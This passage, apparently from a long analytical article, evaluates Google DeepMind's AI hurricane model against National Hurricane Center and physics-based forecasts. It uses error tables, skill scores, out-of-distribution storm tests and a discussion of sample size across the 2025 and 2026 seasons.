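Alet and colleagues avoided this by training DeepMind's model on a score that rewards a realistic spread among ensemble members. On that score, where lower is better, a network that always predicted 95 mph would average 21 in this example, and one that always predicted 80 mph would average 15. A network that put a random 30 percent of its members at 130 mph and the rest at 80 mph would average 10.5. So the best strategy is to include the jump in the right share of members. But those members still average 95 mph, so forecasters who look only at GDMI may miss the warning.

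The model's training on storm records also helps, and Chalumeau and colleagues' results suggest how much. They tested FGN, the type of network behind DeepMind's hurricane model, on cyclones that reached hurricane strength in 2025. FGN forecast storm locations better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, and it also placed the strongest winds better. But it tended to underestimate the strength of those winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference data on average.

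Those winds came from the network's ordinary weather maps. GDMI's intensity comes from separate outputs that Google trained on storm records, so the test doesn't show that GDMI has the same fault. The researchers also used only one forecast per storm, which started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind. NHC forecasters working on Isaias had a new run every six hours and could watch the storm develop.

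The 2025 forecasts are a more direct test. Local 10 reported that DeepMind's ensemble was the best at predicting rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter lead times. A likely reason is that the network doesn't receive the storm's measured strength or the details of its core, which matter most in the first day. Google improved its tracking program that September, so the full-season results may understate how well the current version performs.

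NHC specialists can use aircraft and satellite data directly, and they have a good record with such storms. Cangialosi and colleagues measured it with the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster who correctly predicts six cases of rapid intensification, misses four and predicts two that don't happen scores 6/12, or 0.5. Among Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, the official forecasts scored higher than the models that were available in real time. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons, so these scores are little evidence of how it compares with the official forecasts. But they make Brennan's claim more plausible, since Isaias strengthened quickly and aircraft were measuring it.

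### The forecast of Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa is the best example of the model predicting a sudden jump in intensity. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), the model gave an 80 percent chance five days ahead that Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, and a chance close to 100 percent two days later. Forecasts from traditional models had varied between a weak storm hitting Haiti and a stronger one heading for Jamaica.

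*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, by the NHC specialist Reinhart, describes the official forecasts for Melissa. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots (46 mph), the NHC predicted that it would reach western Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots (144 mph). The NHC later forecast a Category 5 landfall nearly three days ahead. Melissa struck with winds of 160 knots (184 mph), which tied the Atlantic record for a landfall.

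DeepMind's model therefore favored a Category 5 landfall about two days before the official forecast did. Yet Reinhart reports that the official forecasts had smaller intensity errors than all the intensity models at lead times of up to four days. The same may have happened with Isaias, for which Google's ensemble gave good odds of a major hurricane while the NHC, according to Brennan, had the smaller errors.

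The model's success partly shaped the official forecasts for Melissa. Google's account also concerns one storm, chosen afterward because the forecast was so good. To judge the 80 percent figure, a researcher would need every storm for which the model gave similar odds of a Category 5 landfall, including any that stayed weak. Such storms are so rare that a reliable test could take many years.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

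Lowry also worried that an AI model might fail in extreme weather absent from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the data.

The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every snapshot in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 millibars. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong storms, to separate the effect of missing storms from that of a smaller training set. For two more, they removed strong storms from just one region, either the western Pacific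 or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random settings and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without any strong storms underestimated intensity. Its forecasts barely went below 980 millibars, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened the storm. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, none of this version's forecasts exceeded a moderate Category 3. Almost all the forecasts from the first and third versions reached Category 5, though about a day late.

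The usual tests would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty version was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker hurricanes and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A forecaster could have trusted it for years before it underestimated a catastrophic hurricane.

The two regional versions did better. They predicted that the storms would strengthen, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. FourCastNet could apply what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

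Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only FourCastNet because it took less computing power to train than newer models. FourCastNet gives a single forecast from each starting state and was trained only on global weather data. DeepMind's model was also trained on storm records, and its training score gave storms extra weight. According to Sun and colleagues, extra weight can help a network learn from rare storms only if its data includes them.

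The result is a poor explanation for any error on Isaias, a Category 3 hurricane, because the model's training records included many storms at least as strong. Melissa wasn't a true test of the limit either. It tied an Atlantic record, but some western Pacific storms have had winds at least as strong, and the regional versions suggest that such examples help.

It is less clear whether DeepMind's model represents storm physics better. Sun and colleagues found that even the version of FourCastNet trained on all the data failed to keep wind and pressure in proper balance near a storm's center. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN reproduced the relationship between the strongest wind and the lowest pressure, once they allowed for its winds being too weak. That is encouraging, but they didn't remove any storms from its training data. The direct test would be to retrain DeepMind's model without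 the strongest storms in either the weather data or the storm records.

Until someone does that, forecasters have a good reason to keep physics-based hurricane models in the blend. These models calculate a storm's winds from equations rather than from past examples, so they can predict a hurricane stronger than any on record. They can also predict winds that are too strong, as the NOAA model did when it forecast 140 mph for Isaias.

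## What the record beyond Isaias shows

Lowry's claim that DeepMind's model is the best "we've ever seen" depends on much more than Isaias. In an article published by KVIA, a Texas television station, after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, a Google DeepMind representative and Wallace Hogsett, then at the NHC, warned against judging the model by one storm. Hogsett thought results over a whole season mattered more. The model has now run for two seasons, and forecasters have published figures for both, though those for 2026 are preliminary.

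### Skill and the no-skill baseline

A model's average track error depends partly on the storms. A hurricane that moves steadily west for a week is easier to forecast than one that stalls and turns, so errors can fall from one year to the next without any improvement in the model. To allow for this, the NHC compares forecasts with those of CLIPER5, a simple program that uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on this baseline:

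skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0 percent, and a perfect one has a skill of 100 percent. For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline missed by an average of 220 miles and DeepMind's model by 48, so the model's skill was 78 percent.

The baseline is only a rough guide to forecast difficulty. Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 1990 to 2009 it explained 67 percent of the year-to-year variation in the official forecast's one-day errors, but only 23 percent at five days. They think the baseline is probably less useful for a single storm, so a skill score for Isaias alone would mean little.

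### The Atlantic in 2025

James Franklin called DeepMind's model "the best guidance we saw this year" in WUSF's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). The NHC's final figures, from March 2026, support him on track at lead times of up to four days. These are the average track errors in miles:

| Lead time | Forecasts compared | DeepMind | Official | HCCA | GFS | No-skill baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
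| 1 day | 170 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 53 | 102 |
| 2 days | 135 | 48 | 57 | 60 | 91 | 220 |
| 3 days | 103 | 77 | 94 | 101 | 148 | 338 |
| 4 days | 78 | 129 | 131 | 136 | 255 | 434 |
| 5 days | 59 | 199 | 194 | 187 | 417 | 493 |

At three days, DeepMind's model had a skill of 77 percent, compared with 72 percent for the NHC's official forecast and 70 percent for HCCA. Cangialosi and colleagues wrote that the model "slightly outperformed" the NHC at lead times of up to three days, though its error at three days was 18 percent smaller. Its lead had nearly disappeared at four days, and it ranked third at five days. The GFS's five-day forecasts had a skill of only 16 percent.

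The official forecast's track skill was near its all-time high in 2025, and DeepMind's model beat it by four to five percentage points one to three days ahead. In 2023–25 the official forecasts were about as skillful as the best consensus models. If that was also true in earlier decades, DeepMind's model probably had more track skill at those lead times than any model before it.

The case for the model is weaker on intensity. In the NHC's final table for 2025, it beat the official forecast at only three of eight lead times, from 36 to 60 hours, and by less than 1 mph each time. It tied at three days and was behind at the other four, although Lowry wrote in June that it had beaten the official forecast at most lead times. It still beat all the specialized hurricane models at lead times of up to four days.

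### A different pattern in the Pacific

The NHC also forecasts storms in the eastern Pacific, where DeepMind's model again did well on track in 2025. But its advantage came at different lead times:

| Lead time | DeepMind's track error compared with the official forecast's, Atlantic | The same, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15% smaller | 1% larger |
| 2 days | 16% smaller | 6% smaller |
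| 3 days | 18% smaller | 14% smaller |
| 4 days | 2% smaller | 27% smaller |
| 5 days | 3% larger | 22% smaller |

If the model were inherently better at short or long lead times, the same pattern would probably appear in both oceans. The difference may come from the particular storms of one season, so the Atlantic figures are not enough to conclude that the model is no help at five days.

The Pacific result is impressive because the official forecasts there were the most accurate on record at lead times of one to five days. The storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but that helped both DeepMind's model and the official forecasts.

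On intensity, however, the official forecast and HCCA were both more accurate than DeepMind's model at every lead time in the Pacific. At 60 hours, the model's average error was about 15 mph, compared with 12 mph for the official forecast. The 2025 record therefore supports Lowry's praise much better for track than for intensity.

### The incomplete record for 2026

In Franklin's figures through September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model again had the most accurate track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Lowry reported that its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30 percent at five days, and that its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. In Lowry's mid-October update, published a week after Isaias, the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones in both oceans.

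That update is the latest season-wide comparison. The NHC published a short summary of its 2025 results near the end of that season and the full report the following March, so its full 2026 figures will probably appear in spring 2027. They may differ a little from Franklin's because the NHC reviews every storm before finalizing them. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) counted 246 Atlantic forecasts for 2025, while the final report counted 240.

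The Atlantic contributed little to the 2026 figures. It had 10 named storms and one hurricane, compared with averages of 14 and seven, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). McNoldy calculated that the season's accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength and duration of storms, was 16 percent of average, the lowest since 1983. Isaias supplied 37 percent of that energy. McNoldy noted satellite evidence that Tropical Storm Fay may briefly have been a hurricane in September, so the NHC's review could give the season a second hurricane.

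Most of the Atlantic storms were also too short-lived to test long forecasts. The NHC verifies a five-day forecast only if the storm is a tropical cyclone both when the forecast starts and five days later. Fay lasted longest, at five days as a named storm with a gap in the middle, but it formed too late to be included in Franklin's September figures. The 30 percent lead at five days must therefore have come almost entirely from the Pacific. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in 2026, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The lead is similar to the model's 22 percent advantage there in 2025, and it doesn't show whether the model has improved on its third place at five days in the Atlantic.

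The 2026 figures have another gap. Lowry wrote in September that DeepMind's model was beating all other publicly available track guidance, but Franklin pointed out that Lowry's data included neither the European Centre's physics-based model nor its AI model. The AI model is a serious competitor on track. It also had smaller track errors than the official forecast in a chart of the 2025 Atlantic and Pacific seasons that Local 10 published. The NHC's 2025 tables leave it out too. HurriLab's comparison for Isaias did include the Centre's AI ensemble, which finished behind DeepMind's model, but it covered only one storm.

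### Where the extra day comes from

Google's claim that its model gives forecasters an extra day comes from the *Nature* paper. The paper's abstract, quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, describes tests on cyclones worldwide from 2023 to 2025. Google DeepMind calculated the average errors at each lead time from the 2023 and 2024 storms. It compared its model mainly with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for track and with HWRF, an older American hurricane model, for intensity.

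Errors grow with lead time, so researchers can express a difference in accuracy as a difference in time. They take the new model's average error at three days and find the lead time at which an older model has the same error. If that lead time is two days, the new model has a one-day advantage.

The NHC's 2025 figures allow a similar check on storms that the model forecast live. According to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on a site where developers share AI models, the network that Google released is the one that ran during that season. Its three-day track error in the Atlantic was 77 miles. Interpolating between the lead times in the NHC's table shows when other forecasts reached the same error:

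| Forecast | Lead time at which its average error was 77 miles | DeepMind's gain |
|---|---|---|
| GFS | 38 hours | 34 hours |
| European Centre's main physics-based model | 49 hours | 23 hours |
| HCCA | 60 hours | 12 hours |
| Official forecast | 63 hours | 9 hours |

Google's claim holds up well when its model is compared with the European one, but the model gained only nine hours over the official forecast, which the public already receives. That comparison is complicated because NHC specialists could use the model's forecasts when writing their own. The gain also varied with lead time and ocean basin. At five days in the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was less than an hour ahead of the European one, while in the Pacific it was about 34 hours ahead.

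DeepMind's advantage in forecasting intensity also depends on which model it is compared with. NOAA has developed HAFS as a successor to HWRF, and in three-day intensity forecasts for the Pacific in 2025, the version called HAFS-B had a slightly smaller average error than DeepMind's model. A one-day advantage over HWRF is therefore not always a one-day advantage over the best hurricane model available.

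Google's citation for the *Nature* paper lists Franklin, Hogsett, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez among the authors. Cangialosi and Martinez were also two of the four people who wrote the NHC's 2025 verification report, so several of the people who evaluate the model have worked with its developers. This is a weak reason to doubt their figures, since anyone with the forecasts and the storm positions can repeat the arithmetic, but it would help if researchers outside the project did so.

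### Why the number of storms matters most

The NHC compared 103 three-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025. They came from at most 11 storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so they amount to fewer than 103 independent tests. If a model misrepresents the high-pressure system steering a hurricane, its forecast six hours later may have much the same error.

Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent forecasts would give an equally reliable average. If each storm has the same number of forecasts, the formula is:

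effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of forecasts, m is the number for each storm, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two forecasts of the same storm. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration:

| Storms | Forecasts per storm | Total forecasts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |

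The effective sample grows in proportion to the number of storms and barely increases with more forecasts for each one. A very quiet Atlantic season therefore makes the models much harder to evaluate, however often they ran during Isaias.

The ranking of two models is usually more reliable than the variation in their errors suggests. A difficult storm tends to increase the errors of both, so the difference between them varies less from storm to storm. Researchers would need to know that difference for every storm to judge how reliable the ranking is, but the NHC's table gives only season averages.

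One storm can change those averages a lot. Melissa raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors for 2025 by roughly 20 to 30 percent at lead times of four to seven days, according to NOAA figures published by Local 10. Without Melissa, the GFS would still have been far behind the leading models, with a five-day error of more than 300 miles. But a change of that size could easily reverse the order of DeepMind's model, HCCA and the official forecast at five days, because only 12 miles separated first from third.

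A fair comparison also has to use the same cases for every model. DeepMind's forecasts weren't available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025. The official forecast's average three-day error was 98 miles over the whole season, but 94 miles on the cases that DeepMind's model also forecast. Comparing the model's 77-mile error with 98 instead of 94 would overstate its lead by about a quarter.

The model has now led in track forecasting in two oceans and, at least provisionally, in two seasons. This is better evidence than a large lead in a single ocean or season would be, because the storms and weather patterns differed each time.

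### The turn that the model mistimed

DeepMind's model mistimed Hurricane Erin's turn out to sea in August 2025, and HCCA forecast the turn better. DeepMind's model still had the smallest average track error for the first three days. NOAA's HAFS had the smallest error after that, according to Local 10.

Lowry's explanation was that track error ignores direction. Forecasters can divide it into an along-track part, for a storm that is ahead of or behind its forecast position, and a cross-track part, for one that is to the left or right of its forecast path. Over short distances:

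track error² ≈ along-track error² + cross-track error²

A forecast that puts a hurricane on the right path but 60 miles behind its true position has the same track error as one that puts it 60 miles too close to the coast. For a storm moving parallel to the shore, the first forecast gets the arrival time wrong, while the second may lead officials to evacuate a town that the storm will miss.

Lowry wrote that HCCA did better on both parts of the error, despite a larger root-mean-square error overall. That can't be true of root-mean-square errors over the same forecasts, because two smaller parts would give a smaller total. His point makes more sense if it applies only to the forecasts around Erin's turn. HCCA could have been more accurate in those few forecasts and less accurate in the many that covered the storm's steadier days.

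The Erin forecast is a reasonable objection to ranking models only by their average error, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's model is generally bad at turns. A month later, the model correctly predicted Hurricane Imelda's turn out to sea. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the models' errors around the turns of many storms.

### The New York blizzard

In February 2026, AI models forecast New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade less accurately than the GFS did. Bloomberg Law's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that the GFS had consistently predicted a major hit, while forecasts from newer AI systems were less certain. Two days before the snow began, forecasters still didn't know how much would fall. Many hesitated to predict more than a foot for parts of New York because the GFS had a poor reputation and no other model's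 forecast matched it.

The blizzard is limited evidence about hurricanes. A hurricane draws its energy from warm water, while a winter storm in the Northeast gets much of its energy from the contrast between cold and warm air. Snow totals also depend on how much precipitation falls and whether it is snow or rain, and a small shift in the boundary between the two can greatly change a city's total. DeepMind's training on tropical cyclone records, which seems to explain much of its success with hurricane intensity, would help little in forecasting a winter storm.

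Results on one kind of storm carry over poorly to another. The GFS, which did best on the blizzard, had just had its worst Atlantic hurricane season in more than two decades. Franklin and Hogsett look at whole seasons of hurricanes, so they would presumably also object to judging AI models by a single blizzard.

In February, the forecasters discounted the GFS because of its record and because its forecast differed from the other models', but it was right. NHC specialists could face the same problem if DeepMind's model, which has a much better record, disagreed with a physics-based model about a hurricane.
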